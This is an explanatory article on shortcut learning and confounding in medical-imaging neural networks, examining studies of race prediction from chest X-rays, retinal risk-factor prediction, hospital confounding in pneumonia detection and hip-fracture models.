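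Age is one such companion. Before adjustment, each standard deviation of thinning went with a 56% higher rate of atrial fibrillation, and adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity cut this to 28%. Older people have thinner ganglion cell layers and more atrial fibrillation, so a network trained on these scans could get part of its accuracy by estimating age. Age can also help a network predict race. In CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, the average age is 56 across images of Black patients and 64 across images of White patients, with a standard deviation of about 17 years in each group. By the formula above, age alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.63.

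The way staff took the image can be just as informative. Hospitals often X-ray very sick patients in bed with a portable machine, and these images look different from those of patients standing in the radiology department. A network that can tell the two apart can partly predict how ill a patient is without using any signs of disease in the lungs. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of tumour slides from many hospitals. Networks can identify which hospital submitted a slide, even after the usual corrections for differences in staining. Because the hospitals treat different populations, recognising the hospital would also help a network predict a patient's race.

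Selection can create an association that doesn't exist in the population. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people smoke and a harmless spot on the retina occurs in 10% of both smokers and non-smokers, 20 smokers and 80 non-smokers have the spot. A clinic photographs every smoker as part of a health check, but photographs non-smokers only if they have the spot. Its collection contains 200 smokers, of whom 20 have the spot, and 80 non-smokers, all of whom have it. A network that learned to classify everyone with the spot as a non-smoker and everyone else as a smoker would be right for 260 of the 280 people, or 93%. At a clinic that photographed everyone, the spot wouldn't help predict smoking.

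Labels can have a similar effect. Huemer's team identified atrial fibrillation largely from hospital records, and a validation study they cite found that these records included about 78% of cases. If doctors are more likely to find the condition in people who are often in hospital for other reasons, a network trained on the records will partly learn to recognise people who are often in hospital.

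An effect in the body should persist at another hospital if the images are good enough to show it, but an effect of the camera or of selection may disappear or even reverse where staff do things differently.

### Why a model trained for one task carries information about others

A network trained to detect disease learns features that are also useful for many other predictions. To detect an enlarged heart, for example, it needs some measure of the heart's size relative to the chest. That measure also varies with sex and age, so the network learns a feature related to sex without being given labels for sex.

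Joint training, in which one backbone feeds several final layers, puts more information about sex and race into the representation. Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together from chest X-rays, and another to predict only disease. They later added new final layers for sex and race to the second network. The jointly trained network's AUC was about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex, but it was no better at detecting disease. A disease model therefore encodes a good deal less about race than the same network design could.

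Pretraining without labels doesn't aim at any medical task. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* introduced the main retinal example, RETFound, in 2023. Its developers trained it on 1.6 million unlabelled images and then adapted it to particular diseases with smaller labelled sets. *An Ensemble Model for Fundus Images to Aid in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, which builds on RETFound, describes the method. The computer divides each photograph into patches and hides 75% of them. An encoder network turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a smaller decoder network uses these to fill in the hidden patches. Training reduces the difference between the filled-in pixels and the real ones. To adapt the model to a disease, developers discard the decoder and add a new final layer to the encoder.

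The width and darkness of the visible arteries help predict a hidden stretch of artery, and the colour of the patient's retina and the brightness of the camera's flash help predict the hidden background. Training therefore pushes the encoder to represent both the patient's anatomy and the conditions of the photograph, either of which may be correlated with age, sex or disease.

RETFound has predicted diseases outside the eye less accurately when tested on other datasets. *Artificial intelligence in stroke risk assessment and management via retinal imaging*, a 2025 review, reports an AUC of 0.75 for stroke in AlzEye. In UK Biobank, the AUC was 0.59 from photographs and 0.56 from OCT scans. The review suggests that the drop may come from overfitting and from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for an unintended reason and so may fail elsewhere.

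Differences between the two groups could also account for part of the drop. In the samples Huemer's team used, the standard deviation of age was about 12 years in AlzEye and 8 in UK Biobank. A network that only estimated age would therefore distinguish stroke patients more accurately in AlzEye. The AlzEye images were also more like those used to pretrain RETFound. According to *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, about 90% of the pretraining photographs came from Moorfields, where all the AlzEye patients were treated, and the rest came from EyePACS.

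*From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a critical review from 2026, says that the prediction of systemic disease has the weakest support of RETFound's well-known claims. It puts the AUCs for heart conditions at roughly 0.58 to 0.64, below those of established risk scores that need no image. It also says that RETFound was pretrained on images from UK Biobank, the source of the test data. This seems to be a mistake, because the pretraining photographs overlap with the AlzEye data instead, on which the scores were higher.

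Pretraining does reduce the number of labels needed, according to the same review. RETFound can reportedly match fully supervised models with only a few hundred labelled examples per task, though in independent comparisons this advantage shrinks or disappears when labels are plentiful. Pretraining can also be useful without eye images. *From retina to heart* describes a comparison in which general models trained on everyday pictures were competitive with RETFound on eye disease, although RETFound did better on heart attack, stroke and heart failure.

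### What a linear probe measures

Researchers usually look for this extra information with a linear probe, a version of the frozen-backbone test in which the new final layer is a weighted sum. They record the representation of every image, which has 1,024 numbers per X-ray in the main network that Glocker and colleagues studied. They then use one group of patients to fit a weight to each number, so that the sum is high for patients who have the attribute and low for those who don't. Finally, they compute the AUC of that sum in a separate group of patients.

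A weighted sum can't do much processing, so a high AUC suggests that the information was already accessible in the representation. But 1,024 weights are enough to combine many weak features, so a probe can succeed even on a representation unrelated to the attribute. Glocker and colleagues showed this by probing four backbones for race on the same CheXpert images. Each AUC below is for distinguishing one group from the other two.

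| What the backbone was trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The backbone trained only on White patients can't have learned a link between race and disease, because race didn't vary in its training data. The ImageNet backbone had not been trained on X-rays. Both did as well as the ordinary disease model. Even the random backbone, which only scrambles the image, preserved enough information for the probe to perform well above chance.

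A successful probe on a disease model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything about race, let alone that its diagnoses depend on race.

### What would show use

To show that a model uses an attribute, an experimenter has to change the attribute, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the original output changes. If the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, and the representation changes by v, the output changes by w · v, the sum of each weight times the change in the number it multiplies.

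In the earlier example of coloured shapes, colour depended on x + y and shape on x − y. The colour output has weights (1, 1). Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1 changes the shape but not the colour, so v is (1, −1). This changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0, so the model encodes shape perfectly but doesn't use it to predict colour. If the weights were (1, 0.5), the same change would move the output by 0.5, and the model would be using shape to predict colour.

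With real patients, v is hard to find. Subtracting the average representation of White patients from that of Black patients would give a direction, but in CheXpert that direction would also reflect the eight-year age difference between the groups. If the output changed, age might be the reason. Matching patients for age and disease would help, but matching can only account for recorded factors.

Glocker and colleagues looked for less direct signs that a model uses demographic information. They resampled the test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, then checked whether the features that separated sick from healthy patients also separated the groups. They saw a pattern for age but no obvious one for sex or race. At a single threshold for the whole population, the CheXpert model still detected 78% of cases of fluid around the lung in White patients and 72%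 in Black patients. The team found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they warn that their methods could miss weak links. Errors in the labels could also produce such a gap, for example if doctors had misdiagnosed one group more often.

The removal experiment by Kim and colleagues tests how well a retrained classifier performs without an attribute, so it can't show whether the original classifier used that attribute. Still, the results fit fairly well with the theory that training gives weight to whatever lowers the error on the task, however much else the representation contains. Across 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model, the strength of the association between attribute and finding in the hospital's records accounted for 51% of the variation in how far the AUC fell. Among the yes-or-no attributes, adding a measure of how well the model encoded the attribute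 improved this kind of prediction by less than one percentage point.

Kim's team also partly addressed the objection that they had removed only linear traces. They repeated the removal for five attributes with a method that also removes some non-linear traces, and the order stayed the same, with sex and race at the bottom.

Their results also show that unequal performance across racial groups is not by itself evidence that a model uses race. The gap in AUC between the groups with the best and worst performance averaged 0.071 across the six models, and removing race from the representation only reduced it to 0.070. The groups differed in how common the findings were, and possibly in how the findings appear on an X-ray, so a classifier can perform unequally across groups even when its representation contains no usable information about race.

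*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a method, shortcut testing, that measures how strongly each model in a set encodes an attribute, such as age, and how unfair its predictions are. If models that encode age more strongly are also more unfair by age, that is evidence of a shortcut. If unfairness does not vary with how strongly age is encoded, it probably has another cause.

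Changing the image would test the backbone and the final layer together. But nobody can specify an edit to an X-ray that changes only race, because nobody knows which features indicate it. Experimenters can instead blur, crop or filter the image and measure how well the model still predicts race.

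## Altered images: experiments on race prediction from X-rays

Race prediction from X-rays is the case in which researchers have worked hardest to find a hidden signal by altering the images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict race, then filtered, shrank, cropped and covered parts of the images to see what would make the prediction fail. Most changes reduced accuracy only slightly, and the team never found the feature that made the prediction possible.

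Most of the data came from three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). The networks classified patients as Asian, Black or White. The AUCs below are for distinguishing Black patients from the other two groups.

| Trained on | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Emory |
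|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| Stanford | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The lowest AUC for any group in these nine tests was 0.914, for Asian patients at Emory. Networks also distinguished Black from White patients in X-rays of the hand and neck, in mammograms (AUC 0.81) and in chest CT scans (0.96, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from other sources).

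A quirk of one hospital can't explain results that hold up this well at others. Gichoya and colleagues add that the Boston and Stanford hospitals each imaged all their patients in the same places and by the same process, "presumably independently of race". This argument is weaker, because even a single hospital takes its images in quite different ways. Kim and colleagues report that 60.5% of the frontal X-rays in the Boston collection came from portable machines.

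Some studies have predicted race less accurately. Gichoya's team cite a study of 1,296 patients in which the AUC for race was only 0.66, and suggest that its training method lowered the score. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* covers echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly between institutions.

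### What the race label records

The labels are patients' self-reported race. Gichoya and colleagues define race as "a social, political, and legal construct" that depends on how others see a person and how that person identifies. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, a more recent study of chest X-rays, uses the same definition. The team left out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded that category differently. Race was also unknown for 15% of the Boston patients and 28% of the Stanford patients.

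The networks therefore learned to predict which of three categories a patient had chosen. Their accuracy shows that something in the images correlates with that choice, but not that the categories are natural divisions of the human body. A network could similarly learn to recognise coal miners by the dust scars in their lungs, even though mining is an occupation and not a biological category. Gichoya's team also point out that there is more genetic variation within races than between them.

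The signal could be physical even though the label is social. Ancestry, diet, work, illness and medical care can all affect the body and can differ between socially defined groups.

### Explanations from patients' records

Gichoya's team tested several explanations by trying to predict race from hospital records without the image. If differences in body size explained the predictions, for example, a patient's body mass index should predict race about as well as the X-ray does.

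| Recorded factor | AUC from the factor alone | AUC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index (Stanford) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density (Emory mammograms) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age (Emory mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Disease labels (Boston) | 0.54–0.61 | 0.98 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together (Emory) | 0.65 | over 0.95 |

The image networks also did well within each band of body mass index (0.92 to 0.99) and on X-rays with no disease label (0.91 to 0.95).

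Even together, the recorded factors explain little. By the formula in the theory section, an AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a separation of 0.54 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.95 to 2.33. If the features are independent, the squares of their separations add, so a network that lost the recorded factors but kept everything else would still have a separation of about 2.27 and an AUC of about 0.945. However, records are much coarser than images. Body mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are.

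Another hypothesis was that racism and hardship gradually damage health, and the networks detect the damage. If so, race should be easier to predict in older patients, but accuracy barely differed between age groups. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* nevertheless suggests that general health and the severity of disease may be involved. Disease labels can't rule this out, because they record whether a patient has pneumonia, for example, but not how severe it is.

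In the paper's summary table, a network trained on a Boston dataset in which the groups had equal rates of disease has an AUC of 0.75. The text doesn't discuss this drop, though it is large enough to deserve attention. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the network may have had too few to learn from.

Bone density was another possible explanation, because earlier studies had found denser bones in Black patients than in White patients. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so the team reduced every pixel above 60% of full brightness to 60% and retrained the networks. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in Boston and 0.945 at Stanford, so the networks probably don't need the exact brightness of the densest bone. But this change preserves the outlines of bright areas and doesn't alter bone that was darker than the cut-off. The team acknowledge that they couldn't check how much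 bone remained in the images.

### What each filter removes

An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate every few pixels. A low-pass filter removes the fine patterns, leaving a blurred picture that still shows the large areas of light and dark. A high-pass filter removes the broad patterns and leaves edges and texture.

Suppose a row of eight pixels has brightness 11, 9, 11, 9, 21, 19, 21, 19. Replacing both pixels in each pair with their average, a crude low-pass filter, gives 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20. The row still has a dark half and a bright half but no texture. Subtracting the averaged row from the original gives 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, which keeps the texture but no longer shows that one half was brighter.

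In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) applied much more precise filters to the Boston X-rays and trained new networks on the results. With low-pass filtering, the networks stayed accurate until the images contained only patterns that repeat a handful of times across the picture. With high-pass filtering, they stayed accurate even when only details a few pixels wide remained and the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the pictures were X-rays.

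Once the broad patterns are gone, the remaining differences in brightness are too faint for a human to see. A network can still do better than a person here because training can give those differences a large weight.

A single signal, rather than one coarse and one fine, could explain the results of both experiments. A sharp edge is made up of waves of every width, so part of it survives either filter. If the signal were the shape of the ribs, for example, a low-pass filter would leave a smudged version of it and a high-pass filter would leave an outline. The results rule out a signal that exists only in fine texture or only in broad shading, but they don't rule out most anatomical and technical explanations.

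Shrinking the images gave similar results. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels or more, and the networks still did better than chance at 4 × 4. A 4 × 4 image has only 16 grey squares, so it can show little beyond how light and dark are spread across the picture.

For noise, blur and covering, the team altered only the test images and kept the original network. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret in this design, because it may only reflect the absence of such images from the training data. Blurring the test images reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, although networks trained on low-pass images still performed well with considerable blur. Retraining avoids this problem, but the new network may rely on different features from the original.

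### Cropping and covering

To find out where in the X-ray the signal was, the team divided each Boston image into a 3 × 3 grid. They blacked out one square at a time and retrained the network. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from the others was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. They then trained networks on one enlarged square alone:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
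| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the networks could identify race from images cropped to one-ninth of their size, and Gichoya and colleagues write that in most cases one square did almost as well as the whole image. The table supports this for the top row but not for the bottom one. Still, no single square is necessary, and most are informative on their own. This rules out, for instance, the theory that the networks were reading a marker placed by staff in one corner.

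When the team covered the areas that heat maps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The original network predicted race better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, and best from the full image.

### Counting grey levels

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the number of pixels at each brightness in an X-ray is enough to predict race. They reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to the percentage of its pixels at each of 255 grey levels, discarding the pixels' positions and therefore every shape in the image. They then trained models on the percentages.

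The best AUC for distinguishing Black patients from everyone else was 0.77, on data pooled from MIMIC-CXR and three other American medical centres. The AUC was 0.60 within MIMIC-CXR and 0.66 for the other three centres together. The pooled figure is probably higher partly because the model recognised where an image was taken. Black patients make up about 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 40% of the others, so a model that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUC of 0.63.

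A stricter test in the same study is more convincing. Burns and colleagues selected 5,718 X-rays of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, all taken on one model of scanner with the same voltage and a narrow range of exposures. The AUC was 0.67 for distinguishing Black patients from everyone else and 0.69 for distinguishing Black from White patients. Grey levels therefore seem to contain modest information about race that age, sex and the main scanner settings don't account for. The team warn that body build could be the reason, because a larger body absorbs more X-rays and changes the balance of light and dark.

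The results don't show that networks trained on full images use grey levels. Those networks had far more information, and when Burns's team trained one, its AUC for race was 0.99. The same kind of network put patients in the right body mass index category only about half of the time, so it is unlikely to have recognised race mainly by body size.

### How staff and machines make the image

An X-ray also depends on how staff position the patient and set up the machine. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by William Lotter as evidence that such technical factors contribute heavily to race prediction. They single out view position, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. According to the title of Lotter's study, "mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias", the tendency of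 a model to miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

View position can contribute to the accuracy without explaining most of it. Suppose that 70% of Black patients and 50% of White patients had their X-rays taken in bed. A network that recognised only whether an X-ray was taken in bed would have an AUC of 0.60. For any single yes-or-no factor to give an AUC of 0.98, the two percentages would have to differ by 96 points. Many technical factors together could give a higher AUC than one alone, but Burns's full-image network still had an AUC of 0.99 when the scanner model, voltage and exposure were held nearly constant. Any technical explanation would therefore have to involve factors that this test didn't fix, such as the patient's posture or the software that adjusts contrast.

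Sutariya and Petersen tried to make X-rays less informative about race without making them less useful for diagnosis. They trained networks to detect disease in 34,400 Boston X-rays, then ran the frozen-backbone test by training a new layer to predict race. They compared untreated images with images altered in one of three ways: blacking out everything beyond a margin around the lungs (masking), cutting the image down to a rectangle around the lungs (cropping), or evening out the contrast in small tiles.

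| Treatment | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Disease AUC, Boston | Disease AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Evening out contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

The researchers conclude that cropping reduces the encoding of race while preserving accuracy on disease. The Stanford results fit this conclusion, but cropping made no difference at Boston. The Stanford images were used only for testing, so the race layer must have been trained on Boston patients. The drop at Stanford may mean that this layer transferred less well, not that the cropped images contained less information about race.

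Masking the area around the lungs in black removes the shoulders and neck, but it also adds a sharp outline around the lungs. A network can learn from the shape of that outline.

### RadDiff's description of the difference

A newer approach uses software to describe the difference between two sets of images in words. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a language model 20 X-rays from each set, along with computer-written captions, and have it propose differences. A second model scores how well each proposal matches each image in the full sets. The method ranks the proposals by the gap between the two sets' average scores and returns the best ones to the language model for another round.

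The team trained a classifier to predict race on 15,000 X-rays, a third each from Asian, Black and White patients. It was right about 75% of the time. They then took the X-rays it had classified with more than 95% confidence and compared those labelled White with those labelled Asian. RadDiff linked the White set to large hiatal hernias, overinflated lungs, and particular positions of catheters and breathing tubes. It linked the Asian set mostly to normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction is "largely driven by non-biological confounders".

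The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Hernias and overinflated lungs are features of the body, and none of the differences the paper lists is a scanner setting. Age could explain several of these differences. In a separate comparison of COVID-19 patients, RadDiff linked overinflated lungs and flattened diaphragms to older people, and both signs also appear in the White set. The team matched patients by age and sex for a study of pneumonia, but they don't describe doing so for the race comparison.

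Choosing images by the classifier's confidence makes sense for studying the classifier, because it selects the images in which the classifier finds the strongest evidence. But it also exaggerates any feature that tends to accompany confident predictions. If the classifier responded to some feature of older lungs, the White set would be weighted toward older patients, who would also have more hernias and catheters. RadDiff would report the catheters even if the classifier did not use them. Shen and colleagues could have tested this by digitally removing the catheters and checking whether the classifier's prediction changed, but they report no such experiment.

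RadDiff is also poorly suited to finding a signal that radiologists can't see. Its captions come from a model that writes radiology reports, so they cover the kinds of things radiologists write about. Even on differences of that kind, its top answer scored only 47% on the RadDiff team's own benchmark. The disease labels that Gichoya's team used included one for tubes and other devices, and together the labels predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61. Catheters and diagnoses may help a network a little, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for an AUC of 0.98.

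### Why removing one feature at a time fails

Suppose two features of an X-ray contain the same information about race. If researchers remove either one and retrain the network, it will use the other, and its accuracy won't change. Testing one feature at a time would therefore make both seem irrelevant, even though removing both would make the prediction fail. Testing every combination of ten candidate features would require training 1,023 new networks.

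The grid experiment suggests that X-rays contain this kind of repetition. If each of the nine squares held independent information, the formula for separations implies that any eight of them would give an AUC above 0.99. The real networks reached about 0.91 with eight squares. Much of the information about race in one square must therefore also be in the others. A property that affects the whole image would produce this pattern, whether it comes from the body, such as soft-tissue thickness, or from the machine, such as contrast.

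Removal experiments can show that a feature isn't necessary for predicting race, and tests on one part of the image alone can show that the part is sufficient. Neither identifies what the original network relies on, because retraining produces a different network. Removing many features at once deals with the problem that several may carry the same information, but Gichoya's team could suppress race prediction only by degrading the images so badly that they would expect diagnosis to fail as well.

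Standardising how hospitals take the images would better show where the signal comes from. Burns and colleagues propose a prospective study in which staff would image every patient on one type of machine, with the same configuration and protocol. If race prediction became much worse, differences in how staff normally take X-rays would be a large part of the explanation. If performance stayed near 0.98, the signal would have to come mostly from the patients' bodies, even if nobody could yet say which feature carried it.

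## Tests for confounding by age, sex, scanner and hospital

Researchers can test for confounding without altering any images. If a network predicts blood pressure only by estimating age, it should be no more accurate than a formula that uses the patient's recorded age, and it should fail to predict differences in blood pressure among people of the same age. Researchers can run the same tests for scanner and hospital if those were recorded.

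### Predicting one attribute through another

Suppose a biomarker has a correlation of 0.5 with age, and a network can estimate age from a photograph with an R² of 0.74, as Poplin's did in UK Biobank. Exact age would predict the biomarker with an R² of 0.5² = 0.25. The network's estimate has a correlation of √0.74 = 0.86 with real age, so its correlation with the biomarker is 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43. The estimate alone would therefore predict the biomarker with an R² of 0.43², or about 0.19.

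A network could therefore reach an R² of 0.19 for a biomarker that leaves no trace of its own in the retina. If the biomarker also has a correlation of 0.4 with sex, and the men and women in the study have similar ages, a network that identified sex perfectly would gain another 0.16, for a total of about 0.35. Poplin's team reported an R² of 0.36 for systolic blood pressure and compared it only with guessing the average.

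The calculation assumes that the biomarker rises or falls with age in a straight line. If it rose until 50 and then fell, its correlation with age could be near zero, but a network could still predict it from age. The correlation also has to come from people with the same spread of ages as the test group. If ages varied half as much, a correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.28, and even a prediction from exact age would have an R² of only 0.08.

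The most doubtful assumption is that, among people of the same age, the network's errors in estimating age are unrelated to the biomarker. In Attia's study, high blood pressure was more common in patients whose ECG age was well above their real age. If the same is true of age estimated from the retina, that estimate will predict blood pressure better than the formula implies. An R² well above 0.19 is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the network has found a separate sign of the biomarker.

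### Age and sex in retinal predictions

Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) tested how far predictions from retinal photographs depend on age and sex in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*. They used 12,000 photographs, four from each of 3,000 people in the Qatar Biobank, and kept a fifth for testing. Their networks predicted age with an R² of 0.89 and sex with an AUC of 0.97, so a network trained to predict another attribute could easily have used either.

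The team first used linear regression to predict each quantity from recorded age and sex alone. The networks did better than this regression for blood pressure, HbA1c, BMI and total cholesterol, but worse for all the other quantities, including testosterone and relative fat mass, a measure of body fat.

They then trained new networks on women alone and on men alone, so that sex could not help with the predictions. Smaller training sets also reduce accuracy, so they trained another network on a random half of the data for comparison. The table shows the R² for each network.

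| Attribute | All data | Random half | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| HbA1c | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The network could hardly tell a man with high testosterone from a man with low testosterone, so it had mostly learned to recognise sex. Testing within age bands would have missed this. Each of the team's four age bands contained both sexes, so the R² for testosterone stayed between 0.45 and 0.61 in all of them.

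Blood pressure is harder to judge. The women-only network reached an R² of 0.44 for systolic pressure, so it can't have relied on sex. The team couldn't rule out age in the same way because they couldn't train a network on people of a single age. When they tested the original network within age bands, its R² was 0.23 to 0.30 in the three younger bands and 0.04 in people over 50. R² would drop somewhat within bands even if the network measured blood pressure directly, because blood pressure tends to vary less among people of similar age. That can hardly explain a value of 0.04, although this estimate comes from only 152 people.

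HbA1c shows a similar pattern. The network's R² of 0.34 was far better than the 0.09 and 0.06 that Poplin and Prenner obtained, which Gerrits and colleagues suggest may be because the populations differed. But the R² was −0.14 in the youngest age band and 0.06 in the oldest, so the network was of little use for comparing one person over 50 with another.

Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the retina contains unique information about blood pressure, HbA1c and relative fat mass. This is reasonable for blood pressure and HbA1c, which the networks predicted better than a linear regression on age and sex did. However, a network could also outperform the regression by modelling more complex effects of age and sex. If blood pressure rises faster with age in women than in men, for example, a simple linear regression would miss that difference. The claim about relative fat mass is weaker, because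 recorded age and sex predicted it better than the photograph did.

### Beer, beans and knees

Age and sex affect the body, so they unsurprisingly show up in images. Hill and colleagues (2024) tested attributes that no doctor would look for in a joint. They trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Murphy's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

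Hill and colleagues don't think these results are due to chance. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes them saying the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". Dartmouth Health, where the team works, attributes the accuracy to shortcut learning. Murphy reports that the team thinks researchers who claim a discovery from such a network need much more proof than a correlation.

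Someone who understood knees perfectly could estimate a patient's sex and build from the X-ray, and if men drink more beer than women, that estimate would help predict who drinks beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article on the language of AI, is therefore not quite right to say that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. A network that recognised only sex would reach an AUC of 0.73 if men made up 70% of the drinkers and 24% of the abstainers. The real difference between the groups is probably smaller, but clues about age, ethnicity or the clinic could account for the rest of the AUC.

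### Recognising the hospital

Hospitals can differ so much in their patients that a model can predict a diagnosis largely by recognising the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

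A network trained on data from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined. When each hospital's patients were tested separately, its AUC was lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It was 0.815 on patients from Indiana, which contributed no training data.

The combined score was higher because most pairs of a patient with pneumonia and one without included one from each hospital. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, but 20% of the other X-rays did. A rule that rated every Mount Sinai patient as high risk, without using the X-ray, had an AUC of 0.861.

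Another network could identify the hospital for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner helped but wasn't essential. When the team divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 could each identify the hospital on its own with at least 95% certainty.

To show that differences in disease rates caused the inflated scores, Zech's team built five training sets from 10,000 patients at each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only each hospital's share of the cases.

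| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the network appeared in the internal test. On the Indiana X-rays, it did best when the rates were equal. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the contrast with the internal scores is large.

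Using X-rays from a single hospital doesn't rule out confounding. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly sorted all 6,254 X-rays into those taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found out afterwards that the departments used different makes of machine and that the computer system stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. This obvious difference had gone unnoticed because nobody had looked for it.

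### Matching patients in the hip-fracture study

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes 20 models trained on 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals. One model detected fractures, and the others predicted five facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the scanner, the technician and the day of the week. All 20 did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for predicting the scanner model and 0.79 for predicting whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

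The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only the hospital variables, with no X-ray, had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray to it made no difference.

The team then changed which patients were in the test set, without retraining the model. They kept the 207 test X-rays with a fracture and selected a similar number without one, choosing those most like the fracture cases in the recorded variables. As they matched on more variables, the model's AUC fell.

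| What the patients had in common | AUC (fracture against no fracture) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, BMI, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

Matching on age and sex, the usual precaution, would have made the model look sound. When cases were also matched on scanner and hospital variables, the AUC had a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which is consistent with guessing. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures from these other variables, not by detecting broken bone.

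Other networks may still be able to detect fractures. The team had shrunk the X-rays to 299 × 299 pixels and reduced each one to ten numbers, which were unlikely to preserve a thin fracture line. The model of scanner predicted eight of the ten numbers better than any other variable did. Only 572 training images showed a fracture. When the team ran the same kind of test on another group's hip-fracture network, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That network first located the hip joint and then analysed it at much higher resolution. However, the team had fewer recorded variables to match on in that test.

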